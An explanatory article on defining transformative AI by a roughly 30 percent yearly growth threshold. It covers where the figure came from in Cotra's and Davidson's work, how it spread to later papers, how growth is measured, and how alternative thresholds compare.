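# Defining transformative AI by explosive economic growth: the 30 percent threshold

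## Growth rates and where the 30 percent definition came from

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition dates from 2016 and was deliberately loose. Since 2020 some forecasters and economists have defined TAI more precisely, as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, or roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3. Forecasters use this threshold to specify the event whose date they are predicting, and economists have used it in models of interest rates and saving. Economists disagree about whether an economy can grow that fast.

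The 30 percent definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, who proposed it in 2020 at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Later papers tend to credit it to her colleague Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on very fast growth there in 2021. Cotra's definition was about how fast AI *could* make the economy grow, but most papers that repeat the number apply it to how fast the economy actually grows.

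### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out the effect of changing prices. If every price doubles and nothing else changes, GDP in current money doubles but real GDP stays the same. When economists speak of growth, they nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a blog post that accompanied his longer report, describes GWP both as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income and as the sum of everything people buy in a year, with each thing weighted by its value. The two are roughly equal because one person's spending becomes another person's income. So GWP can double because there are twice as many people, or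 because the same people earn twice as much by making more things or better ones.

Output per person is GDP or GWP divided by population, and it tracks living standards more closely than total output does. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries, usually represented by the United States, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. GWP has grown faster, at about 3 percent a year since 1900, because the world's population has been rising and poorer countries have been catching up.

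Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines the more familiar labour productivity as GDP per hour of labour. Buying workers better machines raises labour productivity, but TFP counts the machines as an input too, so it rises only when the same workers produce more with the same machines. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of extra hours and extra capital from output growth, which is why RAND, a research institute, describes it as the "residual". Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent, hours grow by 1 percent, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

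An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate *g* doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, with *g* as a fraction, so that 3 percent is 0.03. Small differences in *g* look harmless over one year and become enormous over ten:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 1.22 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 |
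| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.05 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Davidson explains what the 30 percent row would mean in everyday life. Improvements in housing, medical care, computers and software that now take ten years would take one. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950; at ten times the speed, the change would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time. By 2021 there were some 3.5 billion smartphone users, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Not every field would have to speed up equally. Fundamental physics could continue at its present pace if other sectors sped up enough to compensate.

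"Ten times faster" is only approximate in these illustrations. Because growth compounds, ten years at 3 percent add 34 percent to the economy, slightly more than one year at 30 percent, and raising growth from 3 to 30 percent shortens the doubling time by a factor of about nine. The gap widens over longer periods, with a hundred years at 3 percent multiplying output by 19 and ten years at 30 percent multiplying it by 13.8. These differences don't affect the debate, but they are a reason to read both "tenfold" and "30 percent" as round numbers.

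### Two definitions without a growth rate

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much attention to give to risks from advanced AI. It judged causes partly by the largest impact they could conceivably have. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, proposed comparing that impact with the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Few causes could have an impact that large, but he thought there was a serious possibility that AI would.

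Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly defined TAI "roughly and conceptually" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to those two revolutions, or a bigger one. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology which people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
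- AI systems that could perform, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages.
- Technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that advances far enough to drive such a transition itself.

Karnofsky called this detailed version "far from precise". Its descriptions of science and surveillance both refer back to a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so they keep the vagueness they were supposed to remove. Only the description of jobs includes a number, which is a share of work, not a rate of growth. Karnofsky also pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the conceptual one. He meant the detailed version to help a person judge, at some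 future date, whether TAI as he pictured it had arrived.

The wording about science and jobs describes what AI could do. Karnofsky says that AI able to do the scientists' work alone might never work alone, because human researchers and AI might get further together. Cotra's growth definition later included the same distinction between what AI could do and what actually happens.

Karnofsky also wanted a broad term. Artificial general intelligence, in the sense he took from Wikipedia, means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. TAI doesn't require this. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might qualify even if it were bad at everything else. Karnofsky used the detailed definition when he put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. His estimate is therefore not a direct forecast of 30 percent growth,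 and it concerns a different event from forecasts that use the growth definition.

Luke Muehlhauser, another Open Philanthropy researcher, later reported that most people who encountered the conceptual definition misunderstood how large a change it meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and what people count as the second and third industrial revolutions. By this standard, a technology on the scale of electrification would not qualify as transformative.

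### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

Putting a date on TAI requires something more precise than a chart that conveys scale. To forecast that date, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI model that uses about as much computation as the human brain. Cotra released the report as a draft for comment, and it did not represent the institutional views of Open Philanthropy. She slightly altered Karnofsky's idea of TAI, defining it as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had, and then asked how large that impact was in terms of growth.

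Cotra repeated the derivation in a 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. World output grew by roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution (before 1700, in her report) and by roughly 1 percent a year after it (after 1850). The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent.

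Cotra compares growth rates by their ratio. The Industrial Revolution added 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth, and TAI on her definition would add between 18 and 27. A ratio is the more natural measure for something that compounds, and few people would call a technology that added 0.9 points to today's growth a second industrial revolution. Still, Cotra chose to apply the historical factor of ten to today's much higher growth rate.

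This is a demanding standard. At 20 percent, the bottom of the range, the world economy doubles in less than four years. Cotra remarked that most economists consider even 6 percent growth implausible in this century. She has also called the 30 percent cut-off arbitrary, and expected growth to pass through about 10 percent on its way there.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra gave a short version of the definition: AI that "makes growth go 10x faster". Her full definition is software that would accelerate growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable to use it. She told the Future of Life Institute that she included this condition because developers might build AI with that capacity but use it for something else, such as a military advantage, and then "we may not observe the full potential of that growth". She is trying to estimate when systems will arrive that would cause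 the acceleration if they were sold on a free market.

With this condition, the definition describes a property of software, just as "flammable" describes a property of a material that may never catch fire. If a government took control of such a system the day it was finished and reserved it for weapons research, growth could stay at 3 percent even though TAI in Cotra's sense existed. GWP could also grow by 30 percent a year without TAI if people learned to copy human minds onto computers and run them faster, a possibility she raises in the same interview.

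Because of this condition, looking up GWP isn't enough to tell whether an AI system meets the definition. Someone has to estimate how fast the economy would have grown if AI had been used more widely, which requires assumptions about what "profitable" covers. A ban on AI doctors would make them unprofitable in the ordinary sense, but Cotra's mention of a free market suggests that she would ignore the ban. Her wording doesn't settle which other obstacles to ignore, such as licensing rules, slow construction permits or customers who prefer a human. Two forecasters could therefore accept her definition and agree on every fact about an AI system, but still disagree about whether it was transformative.

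### What Davidson defined

Cotra's report put the chance of TAI at about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. Davidson thought these were high probabilities for an extraordinary claim and asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss them. He reasoned that if economics gave good grounds for expecting GWP to grow by about 3 percent a year until 2100, it would also give good grounds for expecting no TAI this century, because TAI would bring growth of 20 or 30 percent. To test this, he defined "explosive growth" as GWP growing by more than 30 percent a year.

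Davidson concluded that economics gives no such grounds for dismissal. He judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and in the accompanying blog post he gave AI-driven explosive growth a probability of at least 10 percent. He gave a probability of at least 25 percent to growth slowing until the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so, about 1.4 percent a year.

Explosive growth and TAI are different sorts of thing, and they come apart at several points:

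| | TAI (Cotra) | Explosive growth (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|
| What the term names | Software | A state of the world economy |
| Growth required | Ten times today's, or 20–30% | More than 30% |
| Does the growth have to happen? | No, only if people used the software wherever it paid | Yes |
| Does AI have to be the cause? | Yes | No |

Davidson explicitly attributes his definition of TAI to Cotra, but his paraphrase omits the condition about profitable use and describes TAI as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at 20 to 30 percent a year. This affects his argument slightly. Steady 3 percent growth until 2100 would rule out AI that drives such growth, but not software that could drive it, because its owners might hold it back or governments might forbid most of its uses. Under the original definition, then, a convincing case for steady growth would show only that TAI will not both exist and be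 widely used. This does not undermine Davidson's result, because he found no such case.

### How the number changed hands

On its opening page, Davidson's report defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent, and TAI as AI that makes GWP grow at 20 to 30 percent. A hurried reader could easily merge the two into "Davidson defines TAI as 30 percent growth". The confusion probably also arose because his report was finished, while Cotra's was a draft marked as work in progress.

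Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explicitly turn the threshold for explosive growth into a definition of TAI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* examines how the prospect of TAI should affect interest rates. They start from Karnofsky's conceptual definition and divide it into two cases: unaligned AI, which causes human extinction, and "aligned transformative AI", which causes global GDP to grow by more than 30 percent a year. They write that their definition follows Davidson and correctly note that he was defining explosive growth, so the decision to define TAI by his threshold is their own. It also suits their purpose. In their model, people save less and borrow more when they expect to be much richer later, which pushes interest rates up. An AI system locked in a government vault would not create that expectation, so they need a definition based on growth that happens,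 and Cotra's conditional would be useless. They call the figures rough approximations and mention that TAI could instead be defined by the tasks it performs.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), lists annual real output growth of at least 30 percent, about ten times the industrial-age average, among the proposed markers of TAI. Its footnote cites a blog post by Davidson, who uses 30 percent to define explosive growth and credits Cotra with the definition of TAI, which has a range of 20 to 30 percent. The draft also says Karnofsky's definition requires a much faster transition than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 definitions set no time limit. The three economists did not adopt the 30 percent threshold themselves. The working paper version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson,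 Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets a much lower threshold of TFP growth at three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

The meaning of the 30 percent figure, as well as its attribution, can change when later papers use it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that save more today because they expect wealth to buy them control over AI labour later. Maresca sets productivity growth after transformative AI arrives at 30 percent, "as per Davidson (2021)". Davidson chose 30 percent as a threshold, in order to ask whether growth in gross world product could get that high. Maresca uses it as an estimate of how fast total factor productivity will grow.

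How much does the change of unit matter? The production function in the model is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha},$$

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *α* capital's share of income, which Maresca sets at 0.36. He calls *A* total factor productivity, but it multiplies labour alone. With labour constant, output in the long run grows at the same rate as *A*, so 30 percent growth in *A* does eventually give 30 percent growth in output and the model lands on Davidson's figure after all. TFP as statisticians measure it is *A* raised to the power 0.64, and it would be growing by only about 18 percent. A reader who took the 30 percent for the statisticians' TFP and put it into the same equation would get output growth of about 50 percent a year. At that rate the economy is 58 times its original size after ten years, against 13.8 times at 30 percent.

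Journalists have made the related mistake of treating the threshold as a prediction. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* credits Davidson with a "startling prediction" that growth could soar to 30 percent before the end of the century. The word "could" keeps the sentence accurate, but "prediction" is a strong word for an outcome to which he gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

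A later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), defines TAI purely by capability, as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. It cites Davidson's 2021 report for the possibility that growth would then accelerate strongly, but reaches 20 to 30 percent by a different argument. Once machines do all the work, output could grow as fast as the stock of computing power, and the paper puts past growth in computing power at roughly that rate. Growth of 20 to 30 percent is thus a possible consequence of TAI under this definition, and the AI would still be transformative without it.

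### How firm the factor of ten is

Cotra's derivation depends on two growth rates, 0.1 percent before the Industrial Revolution and 1 percent after it. Statisticians did not record world output in 1700, so researchers reconstruct it from estimates of population and living standards, and some of their results differ from her figures.

Davidson cites a series by David Roodman, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, that goes back to 10,000 BCE. In it, GWP growth first exceeds 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The 1400 figure fits poorly with Cotra's 0.1 percent for the era just before industry, unless growth fell again between 1400 and 1700. If the starting rate was 0.3 percent, the rise to 1 percent after 1850 was roughly threefold.

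The threshold moves with these choices. Taking 0.1 and 1 percent from Cotra and 0.3 and 3 percent from the Roodman series, the same method of reasoning gives:

| Growth before | Growth after | Acceleration | Applied to today's 2–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 1% (after 1850) | 10 times | 20–30% |
| 0.3% (1400) | 1% (after 1850) | about 3 times | about 7–10% |
| 0.3% (1400) | 3% (soon after 1900) | 10 times | 20–30% |
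| 0.1% (before 1700) | 3% (soon after 1900) | 30 times | 60–90% |

Mixing rates from different sources like this is poor practice for a historian, but it shows how much the threshold can vary under the same analogy with the Industrial Revolution. An author who dated the revolution's effects to 1850 and accepted the medieval figure would call AI transformative at growth rates well below 15 percent. An author who dated the full effect to the twentieth century and accepted the lower starting rate would require growth of more than 50 percent.

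Better data might narrow this range, but probably not soon. Davidson calculated the early rates in the Roodman series by assuming constant growth between data points, so the rate for 1400 is an average over the surrounding years. He warns that the data are very uncertain, and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. He writes that the economy took "hundreds of years" to double before 1700, which is consistent with both 0.1 percent annual growth (doubling in about 690 years) and 0.3 percent (about 230 years).

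A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what the Industrial Revolution was, as Cotra herself explained to the Future of Life Institute. Some people divide the history of growth into distinct modes (hunting and gathering, farming, then industry), with a jump in the growth rate between each. On that view, the jump to industry has a definite size, and it makes sense to talk about another jump of the same size. Others think growth rates have been rising more or less smoothly for thousands of years. On their view, the Industrial Revolution was a period when acceleration was somewhat above trend, with further acceleration before and after it, so its size depends on the start and end dates one chooses.

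The smooth view also leads to 30 percent. In the Roodman series, growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and about five hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The next tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent, and Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation puts that only a few decades away. On this reading, 30 percent has no special connection with steam engines or the year 1700. The figure looks neat partly because we count in tens, and an eightfold step from 3 percent would have given 24 percent instead.

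## Choosing a threshold and writing it down exactly

The definition "AI that brings 30 percent growth" doesn't specify whose economy has to grow, whether population growth counts, how many years the growth must last, or whether the growth has to happen at all. Authors have answered these questions differently, and their thresholds, converted to a common unit, range from about 5 percent a year to 100 percent.

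### The main thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the wording of Davidson's 30 percent threshold. They call growth explosive when real GWP in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. This differs from Davidson's definition only after output has fallen, because otherwise the highest earlier value is last year's.

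According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, the research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, instead requires TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical averages. Nielsen (2025) credits Brynjolfsson with a threshold of "at least 5x" and refers to productivity without specifying TFP. Forecasters who use the range have to pick one end, because AI that made TFP grow four times as fast would meet a threshold of three but not five.

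Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a criterion based on doublings to distinguish slow from fast "takeoff", the passage from AI like today's to AI that is far more capable. According to Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano calls takeoff slow if GWP completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means average growth of 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. The order matters because any year in which output doubles normally falls within some four-year period in which output at least doubles, so without a rule about the order every takeoff would count as slow. Christiano's criterion doesn't define TAI, but people use it in the same arguments, and its two growth thresholds can be compared with the others.

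### Converting TFP growth into output growth

A threshold for TFP looks much lower than one for GWP, partly because the units differ. A standard equation for output per worker is

$$y = A k^{\alpha},$$

where *A* is TFP, *k* is capital per worker and *α* is capital's share of income. Growth in *y* is then roughly the growth of *A* plus *α* times the growth of *k*. When TFP rises, workers produce more, people invest part of the extra output, and each worker ends up with more capital, a process that RAND calls capital deepening. If people keep investing the same share of income, capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker. Writing *g* for that common rate gives

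$$g = g_{TFP} + \alpha g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{g_{TFP}}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year and capital earns 40 percent of income. Output per worker then grows by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 percent a year. If AI triples TFP growth, the long-run rate rises to 3 / 0.6 = 5 percent, and if AI multiplies it by five, to 5 / 0.6, or about 8 percent. Growth reaches these rates gradually because capital at first keeps growing at its old pace. In the first year, output per worker grows by only about 3.7 percent in the first case and 5.7 percent in the second.

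| Threshold | Yearly growth in output | Doubling time | Period | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth three times normal | about 5%, per worker | 14 years | Long run | Yes |
| TFP growth five times normal | about 8%, per worker | 9 years | Long run | Yes |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19%, world total | 4 years | Four years | No |
| Davidson's explosive growth | over 30%, world total | under 2.6 years | Yearly rate | No |
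| Erdil and Besiroglu | over 30% above the highest earlier year, world total | under 2.6 years | One year | No |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100%, world total | 1 year | One year | No |

Two economists can therefore both talk about "transformative AI" and mean growth rates that differ by a factor of about four to six. Over ten years, output per worker grows to 1.6 times its starting level at 5 percent a year, 2.2 times at 8 percent, and almost 14 times at 30 percent. The gap is a little narrower for total output, since the TFP thresholds correspond to total growth of about 6 to 9 percent a year if the number of workers grows by 1 percent a year. For output per worker to grow by 30 percent a year in this model, TFP must grow by about 17 percent a year, which is 17 times the normal rate.

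These figures depend on what "historical averages" means. An author who took normal TFP growth to be 0.5 percent would call AI transformative at long-run growth of 2.5 to 4 percent, which many people would consider good but not transformative. If normal growth were 1.5 percent, the range would be 7.5 to 12.5 percent. A usable version of the definition has to specify the country, the years that the average covers and the statistical series.

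The conversion also assumes that capital's share stays at 40 percent, and AI might change that. If machines took over most work and capital's share rose to 90 percent, TFP growth of 3 percent would give long-run output growth of 3 / 0.1, or 30 percent. The TFP threshold and the 30 percent threshold would then describe nearly the same economy. So the gap between them is partly a difference in definition and partly a disagreement about how far AI will replace labour.

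### How high to set the rate

A high threshold excludes ordinary booms, which might add a percentage point or two to world growth. But it also gives little warning. If a government waited for three years of 30 percent growth before revising its tax system, the economy would more than double in the meantime.

A lower threshold gives earlier warning and still marks an enormous change, but familiar kinds of growth are more likely to meet it. China's economy grew by more than 8 percent a year on average for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Someone who uses a threshold of 5 or 8 percent has to exclude this catch-up growth, for instance by counting only countries at the technological frontier.

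One option is to use more than one threshold. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish transformative AI from "radically transformative AI", using electricity, nuclear power and the domestication of plants as historical comparisons. Their levels describe changes in society, but a forecaster could set levels for economic growth in the same way, and publish one probability for 5 percent growth and another for 30 percent. This seems better than arguing over which of the two should define transformative AI.

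In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues go further and doubt that any single indicator will have a sharp boundary for TAI. They propose tracking many at once, including the computing power devoted to AI, wages, interest rates, the rates at which companies form and fail, and labour's share of income. Many indicators give a fuller picture than one number, but they are much less useful for a forecast, because two people can look at the same charts and disagree about whether TAI has arrived.

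The draft also discusses thresholds that count tasks, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's suggestion of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The three economists object that the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some of them over. We have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, so by that count the transformation has already happened. A growth rate avoids this problem because it compares each year's output with the previous year's.

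### The world, the frontier or any country

An AI boom would probably begin in a few countries, so GWP growth would be slow to reach the threshold. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output starts growing by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world continues at 3 percent. World growth in the first year is just under 10 percent. It rises as the country's share of output grows, but it never reaches 30 percent because the rest of the world is still growing more slowly. If the country grew by 40 percent a year instead, world growth would take about seven years to pass 30 percent.

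Counting 30 percent growth in any country would include booms that have nothing to do with a new kind of technology, because small economies sometimes grow this fast for other reasons. Guyana, with fewer than a million people, began producing offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its real GDP grew by more than 60 percent in 2022. Neither requiring the growth to last nor adding a rule about earlier peaks would have excluded it, because its growth averaged more than 30 percent a year from 2020 to 2024 and most of those years set a new record by a wide margin. Using GWP does exclude it. Guyana produced around a hundredth of one percent of world output, so even its best year added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

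Restricting the definition to rich countries at the technological frontier excludes most oil discoveries and all catch-up growth, and these countries also tend to have the best statistics. Even so, the rule needs a minimum economy size. Ireland's statistics office reported in 2016 that real GDP had grown 26 percent in 2015. Multinational companies had moved patents and other assets onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries, so the income from those assets counted as Irish output. Ireland is a rich country, and its growth that year would have passed the lower end of Cotra's 20 to 30 percent. A world total is much less prone to this kind of error, because moving output from one country's accounts to another's should not change the sum.

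The choice of territory also affects what "ten times faster" means. Erdil and Besiroglu first describe explosive growth as ten times faster than growth in today's frontier economies, but then define it exactly in terms of GWP. Output per person at the frontier grows by only about 2 percent a year, so ten times that rate would be nearer 20 percent than 30. A definition based on frontier economies should probably use a lower threshold.

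GWP is the safest choice for forecasting if the threshold is as high as 30 percent and a delay of some years is acceptable. A large frontier economy such as the United States works better for early warning.

### Total output or output per person

Output per person is the better guide to living standards, but total output determines how much people can spend on research, armies or anything else. The choice between the two measures hardly matters at a threshold of 30 percent, because population growth of 1 percent would account for only one of the thirty percentage points. It matters more near 5 percent, where the same population growth would account for a fifth of the total.

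AI makes "per worker" ambiguous. In one of their models, Erdil and Besiroglu let the labour force consist of humans and "digital workers", AI systems that do the same work as people. If the number of digital workers doubled and output doubled with it, output per worker in this sense would stay flat while output per person rose sharply. A definition for an economy with a lot of AI should divide output by the number of people.

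### One year or several

The simplest rule counts any single year in which output grows by more than 30 percent, but it can mistakenly count a recovery from a disaster. Suppose a war or a pandemic cuts GWP from 100 to 70, and the next year it returns to 100. Growth in the recovery year is 43 percent, although the world is no richer than before the disaster. Even a fall of about 23 percent is enough for a full recovery the next year to register as 30 percent growth.

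Erdil and Besiroglu compare GWP with its highest earlier value to exclude this case. After a fall from 100 to 70, GWP has to exceed 130 to qualify, so a return to 100 doesn't count. The rule can also delay a true positive. If AI helped output rise from 70 to 120 in one year and to 160 in the next, the first year's growth of 71 percent wouldn't count, because 120 is below 130. The second year would count, because 160 is more than 130 percent of the new record of 120. A delay of about a year seems acceptable, since the rule excludes every simple recovery.

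Christiano's four-year doubling lacks this protection. If a catastrophe halved GWP and the world rebuilt within four years, the recovery would count as a doubling. A crash that deep is far less likely than one of 23 percent, but the same clause would fix the problem by requiring GWP to reach twice its highest earlier value.

The clause doesn't exclude a single year of unusually high output. If GWP went from 100 to 131 and back to 100, because of a statistical error or a brief burst of production, the middle year would satisfy Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Averaging growth over a longer period reduces this problem. For output to double over four years with growth of 3 percent in three of them, it would have to grow 83 percent in the remaining year.

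A stricter rule about duration also excludes some changes that people might want to count. Erdil and Besiroglu examine the argument that AI could quickly automate a large share of work, so that output jumps to a much higher level and growth then slows again. Economists call this kind of one-time rise a level effect. Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year rule would count the jump if it was big enough, and they accept that the surge might be temporary.

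Ordinary inventions can also raise growth temporarily, on a smaller scale. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes innovations that raise productivity growth while businesses are adopting them and stop doing so once the market is saturated. It contrasts these with general-purpose technologies, which are useful across much of the economy, and with inventions that improve the process of inventing. If AI's boost to growth faded in the same way, AI might still count as transformative under a one-year rule but would not under a ten-year rule.

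Which rule is better depends on what the definition is for. If the question is whether the world will become unrecognisable, the total rise in output matters most, and a jump to five times the old level is surely transformative even if growth then returns to 3 percent. A growth theorist testing whether the economy has moved to a permanently faster path needs to look at a long period. The TFP definition seems closer to this second purpose, since comparing a single year with historical averages makes little sense.

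### Actual growth, potential growth and the cause

*The Economics of p(doom)* includes a condition similar to Cotra's about profitable use, defining TAI as AI that would fully automate human labour "if implemented". Such definitions suit people who need to know when dangerous or valuable systems will exist, even if nobody is selling them. Kokotajlo describes a possible cold war in which rival powers keep most of the world's best AI research to themselves, so that GWP could accelerate but doesn't. A definition based on actual growth would miss those systems, but it is easier to check against published figures.

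A definition based on actual growth must also say whether AI has to be the cause. At 30 percent a year, this requirement makes little difference in practice. Kokotajlo considers whether space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could accelerate the world economy, and thinks it very unlikely that any of them would do so within about twenty years. At 5 percent, the cause matters much more, because a few extra percentage points of growth could have several sources, and a definition that requires AI to be the cause needs a method for separating them.

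There is no established method for isolating AI's contribution to growth. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists this as something economists might learn to do. The Decoder reports Brynjolfsson's view that AI is already raising American productivity, but notes that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth in GDP. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if the AI that runs there never makes anyone more productive. This favours using total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the contribution of capital, though a rise in TFP doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

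Some authors leave growth out of the definition. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked each contributor to a conference volume to assume that a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and to work out what would follow. Their description of this assignment in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* mentions no growth threshold. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and refers to millions of systems that match or surpass the best human minds at nearly all cognitive work. Wladawsky-Berger reports that in December 2025 the same three economists and two co-editors defined TAI in another collection as AI that causes a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution but in much less time, again without a growth figure.

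It can be reasonable to define transformative AI (TAI) by its abilities for one purpose and by economic growth for another. If TAI means AI that triples the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), then "TAI will triple TFP growth" is true by definition, so nobody can test it. Researchers who study the effect of AI on growth therefore have to define the AI by its abilities, while forecasters who want a date they can later check have good reason to define the event by growth.

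### An exact wording

A forecaster who wants an event that others can check, and is willing to wait for it, might write, "Real GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier annual value in each of three consecutive years." This adds a duration condition to Erdil and Besiroglu's wording. A recovery from a crash wouldn't qualify, nor would a single unusual year, and an oil boom in a small country would be too small to matter. By the third year, output must be at least about 2.2 times its peak before the three years began.

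The sentence doesn't mention AI, so a forecaster estimating the probability of AI-driven growth would have to add a clause about the cause and name someone to judge it. It also excludes an economy that triples in a single year and then grows by 3 percent. To include that case, the forecaster could replace the three yearly tests with a single test of the level of GWP, such as whether it reaches 2.2 times its previous peak within three years of that peak, but then a freak year could again produce a false positive.

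## Choosing how to measure output

A threshold of 130 percent of the previous peak in real GWP still leaves open which prices to use. An economy produces haircuts, steel and software, and statisticians can only add these up by multiplying each quantity by a price. Prices change relative to one another every year, so the growth rate depends on which year's prices they pick. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, a Federal Reserve paper, calculated American growth in 1998 at the prices of four different years:

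| Prices used | US real growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US economic growth passed the 30 percent threshold in 1998, though that year is not regarded as a second industrial revolution. Much of the difference from standard growth figures comes from computers, whose output was growing fast and whose prices had fallen enormously since 1970.

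### Fixed and chained prices

A fixed-base-year measure values the output of every year at the prices of one chosen year. The United States calculated real GDP this way until 1996. The goods whose prices fall fastest tend to be the ones whose output grows fastest, and old prices give those goods the most weight. Economists call this error substitution bias. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, used to move the base year forward about every five years. Each move improved the figures for recent years, made those for distant years worse, and changed the published history.

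A chain-weighted measure uses only the prices of neighbouring years. Statisticians calculate growth from each year to the next and multiply the results together to get a long series. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives the formula for one link in the chain, which bears the name of the economist Irving Fisher:

$$\frac{Q_t}{Q_{t-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_{t-1}q_t}{\sum p_{t-1}q_{t-1}} \times \frac{\sum p_t q_t}{\sum p_t q_{t-1}}}$$

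Here *p* and *q* are the price and quantity of each good. The left-hand fraction is growth at last year's prices, the right-hand fraction is growth at this year's, and the formula takes their geometric mean. Growth in 1998 therefore depends only on prices in 1997 and 1998, whatever base year the published table uses.

When changes are small, chained growth comes very close to a simple weighted average:

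$$g \approx \sum_i s_i g_i,$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the growth in output of good *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its share of total spending. A good on which people spend a fifth of their money counts for a fifth of growth.

### One boom, two growth rates

Suppose a sector that AI has transformed accounts for 20 percent of spending and doubles its output in a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Measured growth is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 2, or 21.6 percent. The sector keeps doubling its output every year, but its products become so cheap that by the fifth year they account for only 5 percent of spending. Measured growth is then 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2, or 6.9 percent.

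At the original prices, the growth rate instead rises towards 100 percent, because the sector's output still counts at its old, high price and so makes up more and more of the total.

| Year | Sector's share of spending | Chained growth | Growth at original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 15% | 16.7% | 34.2% |
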